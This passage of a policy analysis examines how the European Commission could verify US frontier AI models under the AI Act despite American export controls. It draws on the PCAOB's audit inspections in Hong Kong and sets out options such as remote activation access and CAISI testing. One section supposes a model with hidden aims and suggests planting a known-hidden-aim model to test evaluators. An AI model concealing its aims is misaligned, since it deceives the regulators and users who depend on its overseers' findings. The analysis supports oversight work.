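More than 30 inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining eight audits by KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They could view but not copy some sensitive material, such as personal data. That December, the PCAOB concluded that it had received complete access. It reported that in seven of the eight audits, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion.

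The threat worked because it had a deadline and because Chinese companies wanted American investors' money. The EU can also threaten to close a large market, but the AI Act sets no date after which a model is automatically withdrawn if access is still refused, so each case depends on whether the Commission is willing to confront the US government.

The agreement also came too late for some of the most sensitive files. Two weeks before the signing, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. An AI developer could likewise keep its most sensitive model out of Europe. The US government would probably guard model weights more closely than the Chinese government guarded the audit papers.

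### An order for white-box access

Suppose the AI Office doubts a claim that an American model has no hidden aims. It orders the developer to provide the weights, activations, training logs and a pre-safeguard version. Washington then tells the company that it needs a licence. The Commission has four realistic options:

| Option | What it can verify | What stays unchecked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| API access from Brussels | Behaviour with and without safeguards; activations and fine-tuning, if the interface allows them | Whether the server runs the model on sale; how the company trained it |
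| EU staff at the developer's American offices | All of that, plus hashes of the weights, training logs and staff's explanations | Records that the company does not produce |
| Tests by a US body that shares the results | The questions that body asked | Questions it did not ask; evidence it cannot share |
| Withdrawal from the EU | Nothing | The whole claim |

A good interface would let the Commission do most of the technical work from Brussels without holding the weights. This would not require a licence under the older reading of export law, although the June letter makes that less certain. The Commission could ask the developer to get written confirmation from Commerce before testing starts, so that it does not lose access during a review.

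Sending staff to the United States would give the Commission the strongest evidence. But EU officials have no enforcement powers there, so they would depend on the company's cooperation and the US government's tolerance. The deemed-export rule would also apply to them. The Commission could appoint American experts, whom the rule does not cover, but sending Brussels a report that contained controlled technology would still be an export. The experts would have to report their conclusions and scores without the technical detail.

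CAISI could run the tests under its agreements with developers. There is a precedent in medicine. Since 2019, American and EU regulators have been able to rely on each other's inspections of many drug factories, after spending years checking that each other's inspectors were competent. The Commission would need similar evidence about CAISI, and could get some by sending its own questions, having an official watch the tests, and including a model whose hidden aim it already knew. Even then, CAISI might find something that the US government did not want to share.

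Withdrawing the model from the European market would protect European customers from some risks, but a model running in America could still attack a European network. European companies would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own software, and the Commission would lose much of its legal power over the developer regarding that model.

The Commission should probably first order remote access that includes the model's activations, and send a small team only for the hashes, logs and interviews. If the US government blocked both, CAISI's results would be useful evidence about dangerous abilities but a weak basis for accepting a claim about hidden aims.

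### Joint tests and the call from 21 countries

National AI institutes have tested models together since 2024. The American and British institutes published joint results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that November and for o1 in December. An international network of institutes, which includes the EU's AI Office but no Chinese body, also began joint exercises in November. Experts from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general knowledge, command of several languages, and a tendency to make things up when summarising a text.

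Anyone could download that model, so the exercise avoided the legal problem of sharing a closed one. Joint tests help institutes find out why their scores for the same model differ, but they don't give any institute a right to test a model that the developer or its government withholds.

On 22 September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, together with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that they want qualified outside experts to have "sufficient access" to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also suggested that UN members consider a new body to set standards and check compliance. The signatories include Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, but not the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan or India.

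The statement is a request and creates no legal duty. Without the United States and China, its supporters cannot settle the export problem for most frontier models. They could still agree to accept one another's tests and to ask developers for the same access, which would make it harder for a company to offer each country different terms.

### What the governments and companies want

The European Commission insists that anyone who sells a model in Europe must follow European law. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told Axios in July that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation". The Commission is also trying to depend less on developers' goodwill. It is designing a standard way for European organisations to access advanced models with ENISA, and plans a secure test platform by the end of 2026. It expects a separate European evaluation capacity to be working in 2027. According to Uuk,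 the Commission has renewed its push for a global agreement since the American midterm elections.

The US government wants to see the most capable models first and then decide which allies see them. Under the June executive order, a classified threshold determines which models the voluntary review covers, so foreign governments cannot tell which ones are included. When the export controls ended, Anthropic promised US officials expanded early access to its models and safeguards, along with help from its engineers, but the announcement included no such promise to the EU.

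Beijing holds that its own authorities must approve foreign access to data in China. In July 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does not reject international bodies. The audit agreement suggests that it will accept inspections when its officials keep a role in them and refusing would cost Chinese companies enough.

Developers mostly want predictable rules, though they also compete for governments' favour. OpenAI's offer in May made Anthropic look uncooperative. Anthropic says that governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that the June order did not meet this standard. It complied anyway and, HSF Kramer notes, negotiated with Commerce instead of suing. Both models were available again in less than three weeks, so a developer facing conflicting demands from Washington and Brussels would probably negotiate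 with Washington first.
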